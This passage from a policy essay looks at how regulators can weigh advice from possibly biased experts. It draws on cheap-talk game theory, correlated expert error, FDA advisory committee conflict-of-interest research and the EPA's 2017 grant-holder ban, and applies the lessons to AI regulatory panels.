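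Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people passed on less information when their interests diverged, and average payoffs were close to the predicted ones. But advisers revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Real advisers may be more honest still, because they have reputations to lose and meet the same officials again. Or they may be less honest, because they can have billions of dollars at stake and the laboratory subjects did not.

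Some of the theory's assumptions are too pessimistic for AI regulation. A regulator with legal powers can check some claims, and an adviser who expects a check has less room to exaggerate. An adviser can also be credible when comparing options. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two products only wants the customer to buy something, so he has no reason to lie about which product is better. His honest advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a company that wants as little regulation as possible might truthfully tell an official which of two risks is worse, provided it doesn't care which one she regulates. If one rule would cost the company even slightly more, it could choose its answer to avoid that rule.

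The theory assumes that the official knows the adviser's bias, which is too optimistic. She may know that an engineer owns shares in a company without knowing whether the shares shift his advice by 0.02 or 0.2. The adviser may also know less than the theory assumes, in which case even an honest report could be wrong.

### A second adviser who leans the other way

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended this theory to an official who consults two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never worthwhile. For example, an official who has heard from one company engineer would learn nothing more from a second who wants the rules looser still. Hearing both always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, they won't reveal the whole truth if each speaks only once, but they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

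Hearing from two experts with opposing biases works because each wants to expose the other's exaggerations. Suppose the truth is 0.5, the engineer wants the official to settle on 0.4, and the safety researcher wants 0.6. If the researcher claims the truth is 0.7, the engineer has a strong reason to show that it isn't. An official who hears only from the researcher has to find the exaggeration herself.

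On this theory, regulators should look for advisers with opposing biases as well as advisers with none. The EU's Advisory Forum, with its commercial and non-commercial co-chairs, is closer to this arrangement than the Scientific Panel is. The theory also suggests a problem with Zenner's view that a panel can include people with industry ties if enough of the others have none. An independent member corrects a colleague's exaggeration only if she can spot it and cares enough to object, and a rival might do both more reliably.

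The two sides rarely know the same things. The engineer may have seen months of internal tests, while the researcher has used only the public version of the model. The researcher can't rebut claims about tests he has never seen, so the official needs to give him access to the evidence as well as including him in the discussion.

Opponents can also share interests. An AI company and a safety organisation may disagree about nearly every proposed rule, but both could gain from exaggerating how powerful the next model will be, the company to attract investors and the organisation to attract attention. If both exaggerate, an official may mistake their agreement for strong confirmation because they are opponents.

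An official has another way to get the truth out of two advisers, even if they share a bias. In a version that Wolitzky describes, the official asks them separately and, if they disagree, makes a decision that both would hate. For two company engineers, this might be a six-month delay to the release. Neither can gain by lying alone, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky warns that the assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. They are particularly unrealistic here, because honest specialists often disagree about AI models, and the official would be punishing them for it.

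### Why 60 experts may count as three

Officials also look for agreement among experts, the last of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Siding with five specialists against 55 who say that a model is dangerous seems reckless, but agreement adds no evidence when people simply adopt someone else's opinion. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by asking a thousand followers.

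Suppose an expert calls 80% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 20% of safe ones. If an official first puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 50%, this expert's warning should raise it to 80%. A warning from a second, equally accurate expert, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, should raise it to 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the figure stays at 80%. It also stays there if the second expert forms her own view but is just as likely to agree with the first when he is wrong as when he is right. On the Scientific Panel, up to 57 members may have to rely on three colleagues' account of confidential documents, so the agreement of a large majority could be worth little more than those three opinions.

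Most experts are neither followers nor completely independent of each other, and a standard statistical formula covers these cases. Suppose n equally reliable experts each estimate the same thing, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If one expert's error has variance v, the error in their average has variance v(1+(n−1)r)/n, compared with v/n if they were independent. The group is therefore equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)r) independent experts. For 60 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 60/18.7, or about three.

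If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 60 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 1.3 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about 5.6 points. Appointing more experts would hardly help, because at that correlation ten are already equivalent to 2.7 independent experts, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Six experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.05 would be equivalent to almost five independent ones, so their average would be more accurate than that of all 60. The 0.3 figure is illustrative, not measured from AI experts, and the real correlation probably varies a good deal between questions.

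One reason to expect AI experts to make the same mistakes is that they rely on the same tests. Reuel and colleagues compared AI policies in the EU, the United States and China with the available technical methods. They found that many risks had no evaluations, and that it was uncertain whether the existing ones measured what they were supposed to. Testing has improved since 2024, but there may still be only a few good results on a new model. If the testers failed to bring out an ability, everyone who relies on their score will underestimate the model in the same way.

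Experts may also face the same limits on access, since developers often decide which versions of a model outsiders can test. Experts in a field read the same papers and learn from the same people. Goldman thinks such indirect influence is very common, even between experts who have never met. Researchers across a field can also share an interest in a particular answer, for example if they exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding. Rules on personal conflicts of interest would not reveal this, because no one in the field has an unusual tie to declare.

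Officials who don't understand the science can still guard against shared error by asking how each expert came to agree. Goldman describes two good answers. The expert may have reached the conclusion independently, through her own experiment. Or she may have listened to a colleague's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that they failed. "I read his report and it seemed sound" is a much worse answer. Officials could also collect written estimates before the experts discuss a question, or have a second team test the model without seeing the first team's results. Choosing experts from 27 countries helps less if they all rely on the same test.

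### Learning enough to ask good questions

Hardwig and Goldman both assume that the official remains a novice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that there is a stage between novice and practitioner. They distinguished "contributory expertise", the ability to do the science, from "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss it fluently with the people who do. Someone can acquire interactional expertise without contributory expertise by talking to specialists for a long time.

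Collins tested this on himself in 2006, after studying gravitational-wave physicists for about three decades without doing any of their research. He and one of these physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to identify the real physicist's answers. Seven couldn't tell and two picked Collins. The test was small and covered his ability to converse about the field, but not whether he could catch a physicist in a mistake.

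American AIDS activists in the late 1980s are a better precedent for regulators, because they used what they learned to change decisions. The sociologist Steven Epstein documented how activists with little or no scientific training taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about how to run drug trials. For example, they objected to rules that excluded patients who were taking other medicines, and some researchers came to agree. On Hardwig's account, it was still up to the researchers to judge whether these objections were good, but the activists knew enough to raise ones that the researchers had to take seriously.

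Even an AI official who couldn't run the test herself could use this kind of knowledge to ask how many attempts the model had at each task, what tools it had, whether the testers had removed its safeguards and what result would have changed the adviser's mind. Kimi K3's average result in the simulated network attack sounds like failure, but an official who also asked about the best attempt would have learned that the model once finished the attack.

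This makes the choice between hiring experts and using volunteers less stark. A few staff who can question advisers properly might give a regulator a good deal of protection, at much lower cost than a full testing centre. Reuel and colleagues argue for closer collaboration with outside researchers and more technical expertise inside public bodies, partly so that officials can turn policy goals into workable requirements.

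But interactional expertise takes years to acquire. Collins spent three decades with one community of physicists, while contract staff at the EU's AI Office can stay for six years at most. An official who leaves AI for another policy area would soon be out of date. Even an official who asks good questions can't detect a lie about an unpublished test unless someone has the power to see the results.

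Who teaches the officials also matters. People learn to talk like specialists by spending time with them, and many specialists in frontier AI work for the companies. An official who learned the subject mostly from company engineers might ask excellent technical questions but share the engineers' assumptions about which risks are serious, which would make her likely to repeat her advisers' mistakes.

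## Whether financial ties change advice: the record of drug committees

To allow for an adviser's bias, an official needs to know roughly how large it is. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside advisers vote in public on whether particular drugs should go on sale. Meeting transcripts record the votes and many of the members' ties to drug companies, so researchers can check whether the two are correlated.

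### How an FDA committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, most of which each cover a single branch of medicine, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most members are doctors and researchers who serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. Drug committees also have a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. An industry representative may also attend but doesn't vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. The voting members are generally special government employees. The FDA pays them for their time, so they are not quite volunteers, but they have careers elsewhere.

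At a typical meeting, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) presents its data, and FDA reviewers present their own analysis of the same data, according to BioPharma Dive. Members of the public may also speak. The committee then questions the presenters and votes on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

Before each meeting, members fill in a form about their investments, jobs, consulting work and grants connected with the topic, and about the finances of their spouses and dependent children. FDA staff told GAO that they rely on these forms and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. If staff find a financial conflict, the member has to miss the meeting unless the FDA grants a waiver. It can do so because it needs the member's expertise or because the interest is too small to be likely to affect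 her work.

The FDA must publish the details of a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it used a waiver to let a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms consider an injection for leg pain. The FDA can also allow a member to take part who has no financial conflict but whose relationships might make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality, and it doesn't publish these permissions.

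GAO counted the results for the FDA's drug committees. The opioid figures cover June 2018 to May 2025, and the others end with fiscal 2024.

| Committees | Meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids (two committees) | 17 | 496 | 15 | 1 |
| Cancer drugs | 26 | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| The other 16 | 81 | 1,893 | 66 | 27 |

The cancer committee had nearly half of the waivers outside the opioid committees, probably because so many cancer specialists work with drug companies. It is hard to judge whether the FDA was right about which financial ties to allow. In 2019 it withdrew its published ten-step procedure for identifying conflicts, intending to update it, but had not issued a replacement by March 2026.

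A committee's vote is only advice, but the FDA usually follows it. The agency went against 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to an investment bank's count cited in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). It less often approves a drug over a committee's objections. The legal scholar Joseph Daval found about one such approval a year between 2010 and 2021, as reported in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven votes, approving two drugs that the committees had opposed and rejecting one that they had supported.

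### Studies of ties and votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) analysed 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

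The researchers chose one yes-or-no question about a drug from each suitable meeting, which gave them 76 votes. Only 23 of these allowed a comparison between members with and without ties, because in the others the committee was unanimous or nobody had a tie. In those 23, members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. For example, if 60% of the members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would have.

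Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, which is odd because a new drug often takes sales from its rivals. Ties to the drug's own maker made no clear difference, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst conflicts with makers, or that members with any industry tie tend to be friendlier to industry in general.

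They also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no result changed. The shift in margins is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes unanimous votes. If a committee supports a drug by ten votes to none and three members have ties, leaving them out cuts the margin to seven even though everyone agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took the unchanged results as proof that its conflict rules were working.

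The economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed a far larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) in two groups. The last column below converts them into percentages, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote yes.

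| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (no clear difference) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) used similar data and found almost no difference between the votes of experts with and without conflicts. Across 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012, experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without 62.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing everyone with a conflict would have changed five committee results, in no consistent direction. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from the drug makers Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, while Lurie's employer was a critic of the industry.

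The findings of the two larger studies may be compatible. In the institute's data for 2002 to 2012, 89.1% of conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5% involved the sponsor, with some members counted in both groups. Only about 11% therefore involved the sponsor alone, the group in which Pham-Kanter found the effect, so an average over all conflicts would mostly hide it.

A more recent systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, also found mixed evidence on members' votes. The link to financial conflicts was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at meetings, and the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with conflicts as for those without.

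### Why a link does not prove influence

The public speakers also show why a link between money and opinions doesn't prove that the money came first. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, sponsors flew speakers in 47 times. A company will naturally pay to fly in a patient whom its drug has helped, and she would probably praise the drug even if she had bought her own ticket.

Companies may choose advisory board members in the same way. They are likely to invite doctors who already think well of their drugs, which could explain much of the odds ratio of 4.97. Expertise could also produce a link, because a specialist who has spent years working on one type of drug will probably have industry grants and may also have good reasons to think that a new drug of that type works.

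Other problems could make the studies understate the influence of money. The FDA recuses some of the people with the largest conflicts, so nobody knows how they would have voted. Researchers count members who fail to declare their ties as having none, which makes the groups with and without ties look more alike than they are. A member with a tie may also persuade colleagues to vote yes. This would raise the number of yes votes in both groups, so researchers would not detect it by comparing them. Lurie and colleagues checked for this by testing whether meetings with more conflicts produced more favourable votes, and found no relationship.

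Pham-Kanter's comparison partly addresses the possibility that members with ties were simply friendlier to industry. If they were, those with ties to several companies should have been about as favourable as those with ties to one. They seemed less favourable, but the gap between odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 is not large, and a rough calculation from the published p-values (0.03 and 0.48) suggests that it could easily be chance. Stronger evidence would come from following the same members over time to see whether their votes on a company's drugs changed after it began paying them.

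These comparisons also don't show which votes were right. If members with financial ties vote to approve more drugs, they may be too lenient, or members without ties may be too strict.

### The 2005 vote on COX-2 painkillers

The best-known argument for excluding committee members with financial ties comes from a vote on COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers widely used for arthritis. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in September 2004 because of evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers whether Vioxx could return and whether two Pfizer drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, should stay on the market. *FDA advisers warn* (Lenzer, 2005) reports that the advisers decided all three drugs carried serious risks and needed the strongest type of warning on their labels. The advisers then voted to allow all three on the market.

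CBS News reported that ten of the 32 had done work for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was applying to sell a similar drug. According to California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry*, 28 of these ten members' 30 votes favoured the drugs, compared with 37 of the other members' 66. These totals and the published results are enough to work out each vote. The first number in each pair is the number of votes to allow the drug.

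| Drug | All 32 members | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstaining | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstaining |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten, the committee would still have supported Celebrex overwhelmingly, but it would have voted to withdraw Bextra and to keep Vioxx off the market. The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the 17 yes votes on Vioxx had fallen at random among the 32 members, there would have been about a 0.6% chance that at least nine of these ten voted yes.

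But the ten may have differed from their colleagues in more than their financial ties. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* notes that the FDA had combined its arthritis committee with its drug safety committee. Arthritis specialists are more likely to have worked for the makers of arthritis drugs, and they see patients whom other painkillers don't help. Safety specialists spend their time on side effects. If most of the ten were arthritis specialists, the two groups might have voted differently even without payments. Comparing members of the same specialty would help separate the effect of payments from that of specialty.

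The recount also assumes that the FDA would have left ten seats empty, when it would probably have filled at least some of them. Nobody knows how the replacements would have voted. Despite the vote, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra that April, and Vioxx never returned.

### Money that declarations miss

A committee member can fill out her disclosure form honestly and still receive money later from the company whose drug she reviewed. Science (2018) examined payments to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. It used a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016. In that period, 40 of the 107 received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

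In 2010, an FDA committee voted seven to one to approve Brilinta, an AstraZeneca drug that prevents blood clots. The FDA mentioned no conflicts among the voting members. All four doctors on the committee later received money from AstraZeneca or firms with similar drugs. The companies paid one of them, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, more than $200,000 in fees and expenses, and AstraZeneca listed nearly $2 million of research money under his name. Halperin said that the research money went to a university for a study whose data monitoring he oversaw, and that the prospect of payment had not influenced his vote, but he agreed that expecting a future reward can bias people.

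No declaration at the time could have shown these payments. The FDA told Science that advisers must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect. Some medical organisations ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties to affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, who led the FDA in the 1990s, thought a similar rule was worth discussing but would be difficult, and that the agency might lose some experts.

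Science's figures show that many advisers could reasonably expect to do business with the companies whose drugs they were judging. The payments don't show that companies were rewarding votes, because leading heart specialists attract research money whether or not they have advised the FDA. A better test would compare payments to advisers with payments to similar doctors who never served on a committee, or compare payments to members who voted yes with payments to those who voted no. Science's figures include neither comparison.

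The investigation also found ties that should have come up earlier. Of the 17 doctors with the largest later payments, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that competitors supported them around the time of a committee meeting. Five of the 11 also had support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had announced none of these ties and issued no waivers. The doctors may not have declared them, or the FDA may have known and decided they didn't matter.

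Money can also reach a member's organisation instead of the member. Genevieve Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, searched for advocacy groups in which such representatives were active. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took drug company money that year. At 11% of the meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review was one of the donors. Members often didn't mention these groups at the meetings. The FDA's form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", an easily overlooked section that takes up about 2% of the form.

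### The 2007 limits on waivers

After the COX-2 vote, some members of Congress wanted to ban all advisers with conflicts. Congress compromised in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which capped the number of waivers per committee seat. The cap fell by five percentage points a year, from 95% (apparently of the 2007 rate) in fiscal 2008 to 75% in fiscal 2012. The law and the FDA's own policies also lowered the maximum size of a conflict that could qualify for a waiver.

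Both studies that GAO reviewed on this point found that waivers became less common after 2008. Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but they remained rare. No more than 4% of meeting participants received one in any year between fiscal 2015 and 2024.

Critics thought the limits deprived the FDA of expertise. The Searle institute reports that the head of the FDA's drug centre said the limits made it hard to fill vacancies with experts in highly technical fields. A coalition of 80 patient groups also asked Congress to relax them. These complaints deserve some weight, but neither came from a neutral party. Officials who need to fill committees have a reason to want looser rules, and surveys cited by Kanter and Mankowitz found that at least two-thirds of patient groups take industry money.

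In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, could damage the heart. Lurie and colleagues note that no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after members with conflicts were excluded. Votes for approval also increased, the opposite of what people who worry about industry money would expect. Members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better than their financial ties did. Cooper and Golec had both worked on the Searle report, so their findings are not fully independent of it.

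The rise in approval votes is hard to interpret because the FDA was also changing which drugs it sent to committees. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the annual share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% between 2011 and 2021. If the later drugs were better, votes for approval could have risen regardless of who was on the committees. The fall in expertise is easier to believe, since companies seek out leading researchers, but its size depends on how expertise is measured.

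Excluding experts with conflicts is probably harder in some fields than in others. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, conflicts affected 51% of appearances on the anaesthetics committee but only 10% on the reproductive health committee. The figure was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees. A strict rule would have removed about half the participants from the anaesthetics meetings, but the FDA could probably have applied one to reproductive health with little trouble.

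### The committees in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the role of drug company employees on committees, which an FDA announcement described as a way to reduce perceived industry influence. The change was smaller than it sounded because industry members had never had a vote and a 1997 law requires drug committees to include an industry representative, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*. The policy did not address the doctors with consulting fees and grants whose votes researchers had studied.

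The FDA then largely stopped consulting the committees. It held 14 meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, and meetings about drugs fell by 72% (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In April 2025 the government fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs because "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). The FDA went nine months without a meeting on a drug application, until it scheduled two for 30 April 2026 (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*).

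Meanwhile, FDA leaders held five "expert panels" during 2025 on subjects such as antidepressants. FDA officials told GAO that the law on advisory committees does not apply to these panels. Lawrence found it unclear how the agency chose the panellists or screened them for conflicts, and many panels consisted largely of people with similar views. Click2Houston covered the panels under the headline *FDA's new expert panels are rife with financial conflicts and fringe views*. The FDA was therefore taking advice from groups outside the usual conflict rules while restricting industry employees on its official committees.

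Some committees returned in the summer of 2026. In July one voted on treatments for melanoma and a muscle-wasting disease, according to the drug-regulation newsletter *This Week at FDA*, published by RAPS. That month another committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with supporters of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little solid evidence that they were safe or effective. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting, and the committee included people who promote peptides, as Perrone (2026) had reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*.

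The peptide vote suggests that an official committee does not guarantee neutral advice, especially if politicians influence who sits on it. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. Critics feared that the White House would choose people for their views, as Kennedy had when he replaced the government's vaccine advisers.

On 30 September the FDA began a nationwide search for new members for every committee with current or expected vacancies (FDA, 2026). At the start of December the White House again made Sara Brenner acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026).

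### From single drugs to rules for every AI company

Drug advisers usually vote on one company's product, using results from clinical trials. AI advisers more often help design tests or decide which models should face stricter rules, and these choices affect many companies. Tidmarsh wanted drug committees to do more such work. He told KFF Health News that they should discuss which outcomes to measure in trials for a disease, a question that "cuts across many different companies".

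Pham-Kanter found that ties to several companies made no clear difference, but this reassuring result probably doesn't carry over to advice on AI regulation. When a committee votes on one drug, a member's ties to the sponsor may be offset by her ties to its rival. When a panel designs a safety test for all AI developers, each of her ties may give her a reason to prefer an easier test, since it would save most developers money. A researcher whose laboratory gets free computing from five developers has little reason to favour one of them, but she may still prefer a test that all five find acceptable. Some choices do divide the industry, such as a limit based on computing power, which puts duties on the largest developers and spares the smaller ones.

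In the FDA meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, 34% of appearances at meetings on general questions involved a conflict, compared with 23% at meetings about a specific product. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings, compared with 14% at the others. The FDA's 2002 disclosure policy covered only meetings about specific products. The FDA classified even the COX-2 meeting as general, though the members voted on three named drugs. An AI regulator that copied this policy would leave much of the advice it receives outside its disclosure rules.

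Bias in advice to AI regulators would also be harder to detect. Researchers could study the FDA's committees because members vote individually and in public on yes-or-no questions. A test for AI models usually develops through drafts and comments instead. Similar research would require a regulator to record which adviser proposed each important change and what financial ties that adviser had at the time.

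Payments after committee service could be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. The EU bans panel members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term. A member who hopes to join a developer afterwards may expect to earn more there in one year than most of the doctors in Science's study received in four.

AI regulators are also less able than the FDA to correct biased advice. The FDA's own staff review the trial data, so they can overrule a committee's vote based on their own analysis. In recent years they have approved most new drugs without consulting a committee. The small safety unit at the EU's AI Office can check much less, so the same bias in its advisers could have more effect on the office's decisions.

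## What exclusion rules do: the record of environmental panels

Rules that exclude advisers usually target people with ties to the companies an agency regulates. In October 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that instead excluded scientists who held EPA research grants and left people who worked for industry eligible.

### The two panels

The EPA had 22 advisory committees at the time, and two had the most influence on its rules. The Science Advisory Board, which has about 40 members, reviews the science behind the agency's regulations and also advises congressional committees. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which has only seven members, reviews the national limits on six common air pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter (fine particles such as soot). By law, its members must include a physician, a member of the National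 Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

The EPA doesn't have to follow CASAC's advice, but if it proposes a limit that differs in an important way from what CASAC recommended, it must explain why, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* (2020). The EU's AI Office has no such duty when it closes an alert from its Scientific Panel. An environmental lawyer, writing in Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), calls agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for an EPA decision to survive in court. That is probably too strong, but it helps explain why each administration cares so much about who sits on the committee.

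### The 2017 directive

Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, ruled that no one who was receiving an EPA grant, or would benefit substantially from one, could serve on its advisory committees. He exempted state, tribal and local governments. He also wanted more members from those governments, members from a wider range of regions, and more frequent rotation. In an EPA press release (2017), he promised that advisers would be "financially independent from the Agency".

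Before the directive, the EPA handled members' grants case by case. Members listed their finances on a form, and ethics officials checked each piece of committee work for conflicts. If a committee discussed a member's own research, that member stepped aside and the public minutes recorded it. Judge Denise Cote described this process in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), one of the rulings on the directive. Under the agency's peer review handbook, a competitively won grant generally raised no question about a scientist's independence on other projects.

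Pruitt's supporters had a reasonable argument. By the EPA's own count, members of three of its panels had received about $77 million in agency grants over three years while serving (The Daily Signal, *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*). The agency chose which research to fund and who sat on CASAC, then asked CASAC to review science the agency had probably paid for, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Administrator Pruitt Cleans Up Advisory Committees*. A scientist who hopes for another grant has some reason not to annoy the people who award it. The law on advisory committees guards against undue influence from the agency as well as from special interests.

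Critics replied that the rule would remove the best people. Former officials argued in briefs described in the Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) that EPA grants are very competitive, so the scientists who win them are likely to be leaders in their fields. The money goes to research institutions after outside review, which limits how far the agency's leaders can use it to reward friends. It is also unclear which way a grant would bias someone. A scientist who wanted to please Pruitt would have recommended weaker limits on pollution, but many of his supporters thought the panels were too keen on regulation.

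The directive's weakest point was its treatment of industry. Federal ethics rules let an adviser work on a matter that affects her employer only as a member of a whole class. In the government's own example, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help to write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, but a university employee may not help to evaluate her own university's performance under an agency grant. Under those rules, company employees and grant holders could both advise on general questions, but not on matters specific to their own company or grant. Pruitt tightened the rule for grant holders but not for company employees.

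### What happened to the membership

The agency began asking members to choose between their grants and their seats. In March 2018 it contacted Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on a panel about particulate matter. He kept his grant, and the agency ended his service.

GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared the committees in January 2017 and about 15 months later. It also covered the 15 months after January 2009, when the previous president took office. The Board of Scientific Counselors, one of two committees whose make-up changed greatly, advises on the agency's research programmes.

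| Share of members from universities | January 2017 | March 2018 | Change over the same period in 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 77% (36 of 47) | 50% (22 of 44) | 83% to 82% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 65% (11 of 17) | 20% (3 of 15) | 55% to 56% |

The number of Science Advisory Board members who did not come from universities doubled, from 11 to 22. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, the number of members from industry rose from one to three, and the number from government rose from three to six.

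The directive caused only part of these two changes, which also reflect the agency's decisions about whom to appoint. The agency told GAO that it had deliberately cut the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board because it thought 77% was too much for one group. It also said that five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had already served six years and could not continue. GAO did not assess whether the advice got better or worse, so the figures don't show whether the agency lost expertise it needed.

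### The 2020 rulings

Three groups of opponents sued. In February 2020 Judge Cote ruled in New York that the ban was arbitrary, because the agency had reversed a long-standing policy without explaining what was wrong with it. The agency's half-page explanation cited no case of a grant holder giving biased advice. There was no evidence that the agency had checked how many members held grants or how removing them would affect the balance of the committees. It had also ignored the scientists who had planned their research on the understanding that they could hold grants while serving on the committees.

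On 15 April Cote struck down the ban but did not make the agency reopen any committee, according to The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. The ban had lasted almost two and a half years by then, and the people appointed under it kept their seats.

The D.C. Circuit reached a similar conclusion six days later. Judge David Tatel wrote that the agency had to base its decisions on the best available science, yet had never considered whether the ban would exclude the best-qualified scientists. He also found that a mandatory rule of this kind needed the approval of the government's ethics office.

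Neither court decided whether grants bias advisers. Tatel noted that the EPA could exclude people it had previously allowed if it explained why. A US agency could therefore probably bar AI researchers who have public grants or company computing credits, if it first gathered evidence and addressed the obvious objections.

### The panel that met without the agency

CASAC's seven members can't be expert in everything that bears on an air pollutant, so the committee used to work with a larger panel for each pollutant. In October 2018 Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the panel on particulate matter and left its work to CASAC. He had just appointed five new members to CASAC, only one of them an independent academic, according to NRDC's *The EPA gives its clean air advisory committee a pro-industry makeover*. NRDC was suing the agency over the grant ban, but CASAC itself wrote to Wheeler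 in April 2019 that it needed more expertise, and asked him to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. He appointed a pool of consultants instead.

Twenty of the former panellists volunteered their time to do the review anyway. They met on 10 and 11 October 2019. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the meeting, and Chris Frey, an environmental engineer at NC State, chaired it. The panellists sent the agency their conclusions less than two weeks later, in time for CASAC's own meeting, as Common Dreams (2019) reported.

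The scientists agreed that the existing limits did not protect public health. They recommended cutting the annual limit on fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. In December 2020 the agency kept both limits.

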